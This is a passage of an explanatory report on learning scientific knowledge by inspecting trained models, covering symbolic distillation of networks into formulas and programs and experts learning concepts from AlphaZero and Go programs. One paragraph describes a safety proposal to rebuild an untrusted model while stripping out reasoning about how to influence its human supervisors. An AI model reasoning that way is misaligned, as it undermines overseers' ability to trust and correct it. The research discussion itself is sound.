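Glyph's concepts added predictive information to the markers already published. An AI agent searched 342,647 medical papers and assembled 411 known markers for 21 diseases. Adding ten Glyph concepts per disease to these markers raised the average score for predicting who would fall ill from 0.749 to 0.774. The gain was larger for sepsis, but dementia prediction did not improve.

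### How many meet the standard?

| Finding | From the internals? | New? | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knots | Borderline (saliency) | Yes | Yes, by proof |
| Permutations | Borderline (saliency) | Yes | Yes, by proof |
| Antibiotics | No | Yes | Yes, in the laboratory and in mice |
| Judges | No | Yes | As a correlation |
| ESM-2 and Evo 2 features | Yes | Mostly not | Yes |
| Hypotheses from text | Concepts only | Some | As correlations |
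| Alzheimer's disease | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| Glyph | Concepts only | A few candidates | As correlations |

None of the eight findings fully meets the standard if a finding has to come from features or circuits inside the model. Counting saliency as well raises the number to two, both of them theorems from 2021. A looser standard could also admit some of the correlations from text and from Glyph, where the concept came from the model and people had not thought to measure it. The count excludes concepts that chess players have learned from a machine and laws that researchers have extracted as equations. Later sections cover both.

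The best-confirmed findings came from the shallowest inspection, partly because the deeper methods are newer and medical confirmation takes years. Another reason is that the fields confirm findings differently. A hint about where to look is enough for mathematicians, because they can prove a guess whatever its source. A doctor who gets the same kind of hint still needs to test it in a trial or a large new group of patients.

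These models have also mostly provided hints. Ernest Davis thought the networks in the mathematical work mainly showed which conjectures deserved attention, and Goodfire describes its contribution as "hypothesis triage". People chose the questions and the data, and in mathematics they also supplied the concept that made sense of the hint. This is compatible with microscope AI, which leaves judgement to people, but it is much less than reading a finished theory out of a model.

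These models were also less powerful than those the proposal is meant for. Each network in the mathematical work took only hours to train on a single graphics processor, and nobody needed to keep any of the eight models out of use for safety. They show that inspection can contribute to new knowledge, but not how much people could learn from a far more capable model.

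## Can a trained network be turned into an equation or a program?

Most of the findings in the previous section were hints about where to look. An equation is more complete knowledge, because people can read it, work out its consequences by hand and test it on cases the network never saw. Symbolic distillation replaces a trained network, or part of it, with a short formula or program that behaves the same way. It has worked best in physics, and in a few other fields where researchers could keep the network very small.

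### Searching for a formula

Ordinary regression starts with a formula, such as y = ax + b, and finds the best values of a and b. Symbolic regression searches for the formula as well. The researcher supplies input variables and a set of operations, such as addition and division, and a program combines them into candidate formulas. The search usually imitates evolution. The program maintains a population of formulas, changes individual symbols, swaps parts between good formulas, adjusts the constants, and keeps those that fit the data well for their length.

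A longer formula can nearly always fit more closely, if only by fitting the noise. The program therefore lists the best formula it has found at each length, and a common rule for choosing among them is to take the one with the highest score:

score = −Δ log(error) / Δ length,

where Δ is the change from the next shorter formula on the list. A formula scores highly if a few extra symbols cut the error by a large factor.

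This kind of search struggles with raw data from complicated systems. Suppose a hundred particles pull on one another, and the data record only how each particle accelerates. The acceleration is f(g₁ + g₂ + … + g₉₉), where each g is the pull of one other particle and f turns the total into an acceleration. If there are a billion candidate formulas for f and a billion for g, a search for both together has to cover 10¹⁸ combinations. Searching for g alone is impossible because the data don't include the pull of any single particle.

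A trained network can supply that column. If one part of the network computes g and another computes f, researchers can record each part's inputs and outputs and fit the two formulas separately, which leaves only 2 × 10⁹ candidates. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues based their method on this shortcut in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020). When they ran a formula search directly on raw data from six particles, it returned a meaningless equation that fitted poorly.

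### Force laws from a graph network

Cranmer and colleagues used a graph network, which treats objects as points and the relations between them as links. Theirs predicts accelerations in three steps:

1. For each pair of particles, a small network takes the properties of both and outputs a list of numbers, called a message.
2. The graph network adds up the messages that arrive at each particle.
3. A second small network takes this sum, along with the particle's own properties, and outputs its acceleration.

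They trained it on simulated particles that obeyed known forces, without giving it the forces. A message could contain 100 numbers, but the training loss penalized the size of the messages, which pushed most of those numbers to almost zero.

There is a mathematical reason to expect such messages to resemble forces. Call the second network φ, and ignore mass for simplicity. If a particle has one neighbour, φ must turn the message e₁ into the force f₁. If it has two, φ must turn e₁ + e₂ into f₁ + f₂. An accurate network therefore has

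φ(e₁ + e₂) = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂),

which means that φ is linear: it can stretch, rotate or flatten its input but not bend it. If a message also has only as many numbers as the force has components, φ can be run backwards, so each message must be a stretched or rotated copy of the true force.

Take a flat, two-dimensional world in which the pull between particles falls off as 1/r, where r is the distance between them. Let Δx and Δy be the distances along each axis and m₂ the mass of the other particle. The pull along x is then proportional to m₂Δx/r², because only a share Δx/r of the total acts in that direction. Cranmer and colleagues limited each message to two numbers and searched for a formula for the first. The search produced these candidates, among others (the scores follow from the errors and lengths):

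| Length | Formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −34.8 Δx / r² | 31.2 | 0.39 |
| 10 | −15.6 m₂Δx / r² | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| 12 | (Δy − 15.6 m₂Δx) / r² | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| 14 | (10.7 Δy − 15.5 m₂Δx) / r² | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| 16 | (4.59 m₂Δy − 15.5 m₂Δx) / r² | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 18 | (4.55 m₂Δy − 15.5 m₂Δx) / r² − 0.238 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The selected formula, of length 16, is the true law expressed along a tilted axis. Nothing required the network to align its two numbers with x and y, so each number mixes the two directions.

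The search needed compact messages to recover the laws. It was tested on four forces, each in two and three dimensions. It recovered the law in all eight tests when the networks' messages had the right number of components, in six with the size penalty, where it failed on electric charges, and in none with unrestricted messages. The unrestricted networks predicted accelerations about as well as the others, so their accuracy could not be used to tell that their messages were unreadable. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) has since recovered all the forces tested, including the one between charges, by pruning the messages during training.

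### A new formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem whose answer nobody knew. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and cosmologists would like to predict how dense the matter around a halo is from the other halos nearby. The data came from a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos. After training, the network was using only one of the 100 numbers in its messages, and the search turned the network into

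δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), where eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆dᵢⱼ)^C₇).

Here δᵢ is the excess density around halo i, Mᵢ is its mass, dᵢⱼ is its distance from halo j, and C₁ to C₇ are fitted constants. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed rule that adds up the mass within a fixed distance.

The new formula and the hand-made rule are more alike than they look. The fitted value of C₇ is about 20, so once the distance term dominates, doubling a neighbour's distance cuts its contribution about a million-fold. In effect, the new formula also adds up the mass within a certain distance. It then divides by a term that grows with the halo's own mass, whereas the hand-made rule multiplies by such a term. Cranmer and colleagues left the interpretation of such differences to later work, so they had a short, accurate formula that no one could yet fully explain.

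They then tested the formula on unfamiliar cases. They removed the halos in the densest surroundings, about 20% of them, trained a new network on the rest, and extracted a new formula, which had the same form as the first.

| | Error on familiar halos | Error on the denser halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network was more accurate than the formula on the kind of halo it was trained on, but its error more than doubled on the others, while the formula's rose by only a tenth. A short formula has less freedom to fit the peculiarities of its training data. Tan and colleagues found something similar when they trained a network on a single trajectory of a chaotic system and extracted formulas from the network. The formulas were not the system's exact equations, but they predicted 200 other trajectories better than the network.

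The dark matter formula came from the network's internals, was new to cosmologists, and held up on data that Cranmer and colleagues had withheld. It therefore comes close to the standard for a discovery by inspection. But all the data came from a simulation, so only observations could confirm that the formula holds in the real universe.

### Gravity from the real solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to real orbits. They took 30 years of NASA data on the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, and trained a graph network to predict accelerations. They didn't supply the masses. Each body had one adjustable number, which training set along with the rest of the network. The formula search tested more than a hundred million candidates and chose

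F = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³,

where **r** is the displacement between the two bodies. This is Newton's law of gravitation, since **r**/r³ has size 1/r².

The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average. Lemos and colleagues then replaced the part of the network that computed forces with the formula and refitted the masses, which cut the error to 1.6%. The largest errors were for bodies that hardly affect any others in the data, such as Venus, which has no moon, because a body's mass can be inferred only from how it moves its neighbours. With the new masses, the formula predicted orbits as well as Newton's law does with the true masses, whereas the original network's orbits drifted off course within months.

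However, Lemos and colleagues had built in a good deal of physics. The network followed Newton's second law by dividing the total force on each body by that body's adjustable number, and his third law by making the forces between two bodies equal and opposite. It took only relative positions as input, and random rotations during training made it treat all directions alike. The researchers also chose spherical coordinates and a logarithmic scale for distances, and limited the formula search to the four operations of arithmetic. The method still had to find how the force depends on mass and distance. The transformer that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law had none of these assumptions built in. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that their result was possible only because of such assumptions. In a field whose laws are still unknown, researchers would have to use weaker ones.

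### From networks to programs

Some knowledge is a procedure, which is easier to write as a program than as an equation. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the conversion of recurrent networks into programs. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry a small memory, called the hidden state, from each step to the next.

Their method first looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, then rewrites its weights in a simpler form that behaves identically. Next, it records the hidden states. In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, which is what one would expect if the network were storing two bits. The method labels the clusters with bits or whole numbers, tabulates how each state leads to the next, and searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the table. For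 the adder, with input digits c and d and a stored bit b, it found

output digit = b XOR c XOR d

new b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, and otherwise 0.

(XOR gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1.) The stored bit is the carry, so the network had learned to add the way children do on paper. Because the result was ordinary code, Michaud and colleagues could then prove that it adds any two binary numbers correctly.

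Michaud and colleagues tried the method on 62 tasks and extracted a correct program for 32. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 of the tasks from examples of inputs and outputs, but missed 13 of the 32 that the method solved. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, since the researchers kept only tasks that their networks had learned perfectly. Extraction often failed when a network stored continuous quantities instead of whole numbers, as in the task of finding the most frequent item in a list. None of the tasks required a new algorithm, and the researchers left transformers to future work.

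A program can also be correct but hard to read. Without the step that simplifies the weights, the code for adding up the last five numbers started with values such as 198 and 483 and mixed five variables together at every step. With the simplification, the code stored the last five numbers and added them.

### Networks small enough to read

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, avoided the need for conversion by training networks so small that people can plot everything they do. To study how animals learn from rewards, they trained the networks to predict each animal's next choice. In one experiment, monkeys chose repeatedly between two options. One gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the odds sometimes switched without warning. Across several such experiments, networks with one to four units did better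 than all of the more than 30 standard models the researchers tried.

A network with one unit remembers a single number, which amounts to the animal's current preference:

L = log(P(A) / P(B)),

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of choosing each option. At L = 0, the animal is indifferent. Ji-An and colleagues plotted the change in L after each trial against L itself, with a separate curve for each combination of choice and reward. A constant learning rate would have produced straight lines, but the curves were bent, which suggests that the monkey's learning rate depended on how strong its preference already was.

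In networks with two units, the value of an unrewarded option drifted towards the value of the other option. Standard models assume that the value an animal places on such an option fades towards zero. When Ji-An and colleagues added the network's rule to a standard model, it predicted choices better than versions with the usual fading, and nearly as well as the network. This is microscope AI on a very small scale, because the rule came from the network, was missing from existing models and works without the network. The test used choices by the same monkeys, so a new experiment would be stronger confirmation.

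The networks that best predicted human choices had 5 to 20 units, too many to plot in this way, so the researchers summarised them with simple regressions. The networks also outperformed the standard models only after 500 to 3,000 trials per animal, but people in such experiments usually complete 150 to 200. To get around this, Ji-An and colleagues trained a large network on all the participants, then trained a small one for each person to imitate it.

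### Billion-parameter models

A network with one or two units had 40 to 80 parameters. Tan and colleagues tried symbolic distillation on language models with more than a billion. They gave a small Llama model sums, products and other numerical tasks, and fitted formulas to its answers. For the product of x₀ and x₁, the search chose

x₀x₁ + x₁ / (1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀).

The first term is the right answer, and the second describes a pattern in the model's mistakes. Nothing suggests that the model computes a sine. Because the formula comes only from questions and answers, it summarises the model's behaviour but doesn't show how the model multiplies.

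Their other experiment did replace parts of a model, the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B. They compressed the input of an MLP block to 32 numbers and its output to 8, then fitted a formula to each of the 8. Replacing the blocks in the four layers that mattered least made the model 9.8% faster and raised its loss by about 10%. By the earlier rule of thumb for loss and training compute, that is roughly the loss of a model trained with a seventh of the compute. Most of the added loss came from the compression rather than the formulas. The aim was speed, and the 32 inputs are mixtures of activations that nobody has named, so a reader can't yet learn anything about language from the formulas.

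### Language models that propose formulas

Language models can also search for formulas by suggesting ones that suit the subject instead of changing symbols at random. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, suspected that good results on famous physics equations came from memory. They wrote 239 problems that a model couldn't just recall, some by rearranging known equations and others by adding invented terms. The best system found the right form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations and 28.1% of the others. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) used a stricter judge, and every method scored in single digits.

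A formula can fit well and still have the wrong form. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *L2G-SR*, give the example of sin x and x − x³/6, which differ by less than 0.0003 at x = 0.5 but are 0.14 and −1.5 at x = 3. They therefore trained a network to estimate from the data how close a candidate is to the true formula in structure, and used this estimate alongside the error to guide the search. Their system came first or second on every measure they report. But their measure of structure leaves out the values of exponents, so only the numerical error could separate an inverse-square law from an inverse-cube law. They used language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Shojaee and colleagues used models that are now old, so neither set of scores is a good guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

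Researchers now use such searches to study behaviour too. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to raise their score, to produce readable models of how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors. A similar search in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) also removes redundant parameters.

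These methods produce the kind of result that microscope AI aims for, but a language model writes the formula instead of people extracting it from a network's internals. People can check the formula against data without trusting the model, which removes some of the danger of taking advice from an AI system. They still depend on the model to propose the formulas they consider.

### Rebuilding a system from a readable plan

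Some AI safety researchers have proposed going beyond single formulas to rebuild a whole system. Developers would train a powerful network that they don't trust, interpret it, and describe in plain language what each part does. They would remove anything undesirable from the description, such as reasoning about how to influence human supervisors. They would then train a small model for each part to do what a person following its description would do, and combine these models into a new system. In an image classifier, for example, one part might take the locations of windows and wheels and output where there is probably a car. Developers could then train a single network to imitate the combined models, so that the system takes less compute to run.

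Turning a network into an equation or a program is attractive because it makes mistakes in understanding the network easier to notice. If people misread a network and then deploy it, whatever they missed is still inside, whereas a new system built from their mistaken description should work less well. The binary adder is a small example, since the extracted program could replace the network and people could prove the program correct.

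For a large model, the plan would have to cover almost everything that matters to its performance, which requires more from interpretability than auditing does. The level of detail is also hard to choose. A plan made of tiny logical steps would preserve the performance but wouldn't help people understand what the system is doing. A plan made of large parts would be easy to follow, but people might be unable to describe a part precisely or do its job themselves. Developers could leave some parts as they are, but they would then have to trust them. The last step produces another opaque network, which the developers could check against the assembly only on the inputs they tried.

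The proposal also differs from microscope AI because people would use the new system, but the plan itself would serve the purpose of microscope AI.

### When there is no short formula

The successes in physics all began with well-chosen variables. Cranmer and colleagues supplied distances and masses, and the simulated dark matter was already sorted into halos. In many sciences the raw data are images or sequences, and Posner and colleagues argue that finding the right variables is a central part of discovery. A network can learn its own variables, but they may not be the ones a person would choose. In the chaotic system that Tan and colleagues studied, the network learned an arbitrary mixture of the usual coordinates, so the extracted formulas didn't look like the textbook equations.

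The search also grows very quickly as formulas get longer. Lemos and colleagues point out that M symbols can form M^L strings of length L. With ten symbols, there are 10⁸ strings of length 8, about as many as their search tested, and 10¹⁶ of length 16. Testing the longer ones at a million a second would take about 300 years. Evolutionary searches avoid testing every formula, but they can miss the best one, and no known method is guaranteed to find it quickly in every case.

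Some knowledge has no short formula, so even an unlimited search would not find one. Matching each country to its capital, for example, takes something close to a full list, and much of a language model's knowledge is like this. Posner and colleagues note that biology and neuroscience often explain things by particular mechanisms rather than universal laws. If a network's representation is fractured, a formula for any one part describes only a fragment of a relationship.

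Tan and colleagues suggest using local formulas when a global one can't be found. Their software samples inputs close to a chosen case and fits a formula that holds only near that case. On eight standard data sets, these formulas matched the network more closely than the straight-line approximations that researchers commonly use. For a model trained on medical records, such a formula might describe how the forecast depends on age and blood pressure for patients similar to a particular patient, and a doctor would need another formula for a very different patient.

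## Can experts learn what a superhuman game-playing AI knows?

Much expert knowledge can't be written as a short formula. A chess grandmaster can sense at a glance that White should attack, a judgement that students learn mostly by studying examples. Chess and Go are good tests of whether people can learn this kind of knowledge from a model, because the best programs play far better than any human and a player's improvement is fairly easy to measure.

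### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess without seeing a single human game. Its neural network takes a position z and outputs

p, v = f(z),

where p gives a probability for each possible next move and v is the expected result of the game. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses the network to look ahead through many lines of play, then chooses a move. AlphaZero trains by playing against itself. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that p moves closer to the search's choices and v moves closer to the actual results. The better network improves the search, which then provides better examples for the network.

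In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether the network had learned anything a chess player would recognise. They defined well over a hundred concepts as functions of the position. For example, one function equals 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Other concepts came from the evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. For each concept, they trained linear probes on the network's activations at every layer and at many stages of its training.

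Many of the probes did badly until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly. Their accuracy usually rose through the first ten or so of the network's 20 main layers and then levelled off. Probes on the raw board and on the untrained network did worse, so training had made the concepts easier to read. McGrath and colleagues also predicted v from the difference in the two sides' piece counts. The best-fitting weights settled close to the values that beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen. The network's evaluation depended on these values early in training, and on king safety and mobility only later.

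Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, found much the same order by studying games between versions of AlphaZero, before he had seen the other results. The 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version in all 100 games, and Kramnik thought this was because it valued pieces more accurately. He thought the 64,000-step version was stronger still mainly because it handled king safety better.

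What people learn from a game-playing network can depend on which training run they inspect. Many experts consider two replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, about equally good. Two of four training runs gave one of these replies a probability of about 90%, and the remaining two runs strongly favored the other reply.

The later layers were harder to explain. Some human concepts were harder to detect there, and most of the patterns that McGrath and colleagues extracted without first choosing a concept to look for remained unexplained. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in a grandmaster-level chess transformer, where probes for human concepts were up to 85% accurate in early layers but only 50 to 65% accurate in deeper ones. These deeper layers probably matter for strong play. *Increasing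 Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studied a network that imitates human players and found that it relied on deeper layers when imitating stronger players.

The transformer that Lomasov and colleagues studied drops close to amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places. Some of what looks alien in a network's deeper layers may therefore be knowledge tied to the positions it trained on rather than superhuman knowledge.

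### Searching for concepts that people lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for knowledge that AlphaZero has and people don't. They write M for what the machine knows and H for what humans know. Probes for familiar concepts can find only the overlap, M ∩ H. The researchers wanted to find M − H, which by their definition includes new ways of using familiar ideas but not strength that comes purely from fast calculation.

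They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the activations of one layer. To find such directions, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with a line that it considered and rejected. If an idea lies behind the chosen plan, the activations should show more of that idea in the chosen line than in the rejected one. They therefore solved this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ = Σᵢ |vᵢ|

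such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t ≤ T.

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the chosen and the rejected line, and T is the length of the lines. Minimising the sum favours a direction that uses few activations. (A direction of all zeros also satisfies these conditions, so a working version has to exclude it, for instance by requiring the chosen line to score higher by at least 1.)

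Suppose a layer had only three activations, and that subtracting the rejected line's activations from the chosen line's gave (1, 1, −1) at one point and (1, −1, 0) at another. Only the first activation is higher in the chosen line both times. With a margin of 1, the solution is v = (1, 0, 0), because using the other two activations would make the sum larger.

Some plans aim to avoid something, such as losing a piece, and for these the method reverses the inequality. Schut and colleagues also added rejected lines that branched off later in the chosen line, which rules out more directions. But one of the layers they searched has 16,384 activations, far more than the comparisons a single position provides, so some direction will nearly always fit. Most directions that fit won't be useful concepts, so the method depends heavily on filtering them.

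Schut and colleagues first filtered for positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, so the differences probably involved things AlphaZero had learned late in training.

The teachability filter then tested whether a concept could help another network. For each direction, the researchers collected positions where it separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. As the student, they took the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's preferred move on fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions to minimise

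Σₓ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x)),

where π(x) is the set of probabilities a network gives to the possible moves in position x, and KL measures how far apart two such sets are. They then tested the student on the remaining positions. In the examples they report, students learned a concept faster from its own positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set, a student reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

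Students trained on a concept's positions also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. The selected positions may therefore have been more instructive in general, as well as teaching a particular concept, which makes the filter's results harder to interpret.

The novelty filter compared each direction with human games. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network. In the 16,384-activation layer, the grandmasters' positions spanned 7,857 independent directions and AlphaZero's spanned 8,269. From each set, the researchers calculated k basic directions, u₁ to uₖ, and measured how well combinations of them could reproduce v:

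novelty = min ‖v − Σᵢ βᵢuᵢ(human)‖² − min ‖v − Σᵢ γᵢuᵢ(AlphaZero)‖².

The weights β and γ are chosen to minimize the errors. A concept passed if AlphaZero's games reproduced it better than grandmasters' games did for every value of k tested. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. A positive score is evidence that an idea is more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters', but grandmasters may still know the idea and rarely get to play it.

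### A retreat and a queen sacrifice

In one of the resulting positions, Black's king is exposed on f8, on the right-hand side of the board as White sees it, and White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack it. Most players would continue the attack with the rook capture Rxh5. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, moving the queen back to White's own edge of the board as the first step in regrouping the pieces on the left-hand side. This slow plan relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to respond, yet AlphaZero finds no other plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that it is hard to label without oversimplifying.

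Another concept is easier to follow on the board. At move 9, a grandmaster chose to put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, where Black attacks it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn move has weakened the position of Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six. White still comes out better because of that weakness, and would be losing if the pawn were not on h6.

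Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but combining them surprised people. In another position that illustrates the same concept, White prepares to sacrifice a pawn near its own king to gain space. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what the two positions have in common. They compared the concept's direction with those of named concepts and found links to "space" and "recapture", which are too broad to tell a player what to do.

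### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player studied three or four concepts, with no overlap between players. The study had three phases:

1. The player solved four puzzles for each concept.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again with the lines of play that AlphaZero had calculated.
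3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

Which puzzles came first and which came last was random. The players never learned which puzzles belonged to the same concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

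Together, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The player who studied the concept with the queen sacrifice solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it. The grandmasters called some of the ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural". Even after seeing the solution, one called a plan a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

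### A concept or a habit?

All four players improved, but this would happen one time in 16 if each had been equally likely to do better or worse. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small for the results they describe, which imply a value of at least about 0.32. The gains add up to 11 puzzles over 13 concepts, and the most even spread consistent with eight rises and two falls is five gains of two, three gains of one and two losses of one. With a standard error of 0.32, an average change of at least 0.85 in either direction would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But this calculation treats the results for the 13 concepts as independent, even though they came from only four people.

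There was also no control group. Players might have done better the second time just because they were used to the puzzles. They may also have learned a general habit, such as distrusting the obvious attack and looking for a quiet move with a long-term purpose. The filters favoured positions that call for such moves, so this habit would have raised scores even if nobody learned any particular concept. Because the puzzles had no labels, the habit would also have been easier to pick up than 13 separate ideas. It might make players worse at ordinary games, where the obvious move is often right.

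Schut and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They present the study as a proof of concept and note that some puzzles may have been harder than others, that players may have overthought them, and that the lessons may have primed players to look for counterintuitive moves. They argue that priming is less likely with world-class players, who routinely look for such moves anyway. That is reasonable, but the low scores in the first phase suggest that the players weren't yet looking for the kind of move AlphaZero plays.

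A better test would train some players on difficult AlphaZero puzzles unrelated to the concept, then give everyone the same final puzzles. The experiments with student networks included a similar comparison, but with random positions instead of difficult ones. Been Kim, who co-authored the study, later worked on new words for machine concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), part of that work, describes the chess concepts as "alien, but learnable". The four grandmasters' scores make "learnable" plausible but don't prove it.

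### How Go players improved

Go, in which players place stones to surround territory, provides much more evidence. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game broke so many conventions that some players thought the operator had made a mistake, according to an insider's account in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). A later version, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard sequences people play in the corners, then found variations that professionals have since adopted.

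Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured the effect on 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to rate each move:

quality = 100% − (win rate of KataGo's move − win rate of the human's move).

The quality of players' moves changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Before superhuman AI, the first new move in a game scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for differences between players and stages of the game. Afterwards, the gap was 0.09 points.

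Players could have achieved this by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues checked. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though nearly every game has reached a sequence nobody has played before by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent was the first to depart from KataGo's preferred moves. Memorisation probably contributed, but it can't explain all of these improvements. However, KataGo resembles the programs that players train with, so players may score better partly because they play in the same style.

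Go also provides a comparison group that the chess study lacked. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, summarises a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army had no access to the new software. They didn't improve significantly, while professionals with access did. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi et al., 2023) found that the quality of professionals' moves rose by about two percentage points in under two years and then levelled off. Younger players improved more, and less skilled players gained more from the software.

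The timing of players' improvement suggests that seeing a strong program's moves wasn't enough. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) analysed 1.3 million professional moves and found that players learned once they could observe the AI's reasoning as well as its moves. They saw this reasoning through analysis software, which shows a program's candidate moves, the predicted continuation and each side's estimated chances of winning. Users can also try their own moves and see the program's replies. Players could have improved through this practice as much as through any explanation.

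### What did inspection add?

Go players made these gains without examining any network's activations. Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues in U of T Magazine's *AI Learns Everything It Knows from Humans* that an AI system can sometimes remain a black box without hindering people who learn from it. Chess players also learned techniques from AlphaZero's published games, such as advancing the pawn on the edge of the board to restrict the enemy king.

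In the grandmaster study, researchers chose the puzzles by inspecting AlphaZero, but the players saw only positions and AlphaZero's calculated lines, much as a Go player would in analysis software. Inspection could still be valuable because it can pick out a few dozen instructive positions from an enormous number and group those that share an idea. Researchers could measure its value by comparing these puzzles with ones chosen using only AlphaZero's moves, such as those where its choice most surprises strong players. Nobody appears to have done this or repeated the original study. AlphaZero's code is proprietary, but *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) has extended the method to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same kind.

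AlphaZero also differs from the model in Hubinger's proposal, which should only predict, not search. AlphaZero searches for winning moves, and the grandmasters learned by studying its choices. Searching is safe in chess, where the program can affect only a board. It also makes teaching easier, because AlphaZero can play on from a rejected move to show why it fails. A model that predicts disease from medical records can't show what would have happened if a doctor had chosen a different treatment.

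More recent work tries to put a program's ideas into words. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) explain a chess move by finding features of the board that appear after it but not after a weaker alternative. A language model proposes each feature as a short piece of code, and their method keeps those that occur more often in winning positions than in losing ones. They then test whether an explanation still works in new positions, including similar ones where a later mistake has lost the advantage. "Black has a pawn on d6" fails this test because it can be true whether or not the advantage remains.

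When Anthropic's Fable 5 explained moves directly, its explanations scored 3.1% on this test, compared with 29.6% with the new method. Fifteen titled players preferred the new explanations 60% of the time, but the confidence interval, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes an even split. Many of the features were familiar, such as having more pieces or keeping both bishops. Press and Golubev don't claim to reproduce the engine's internal reasoning. They asked players which explanation they preferred, but didn't ask whether it improved their play.

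*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) instead measures how well a player can follow a strategy from a written description. It warns that a plausible description may leave out key details and lead to much worse play. For the queen sacrifice, a description that didn't mention the pawn on h6 would lead White into a lost position.

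## What if a model's concepts are beyond human understanding?

A chess idea that surprises a grandmaster still involves pieces and squares that any player can see. A model that has learned most of medicine or physics might use concepts with no familiar parts. Researchers could then have an accurate account of the model that nobody could follow. Microscope AI would then fail at the last step, when a person is meant to learn from the model.

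### Olah's curve

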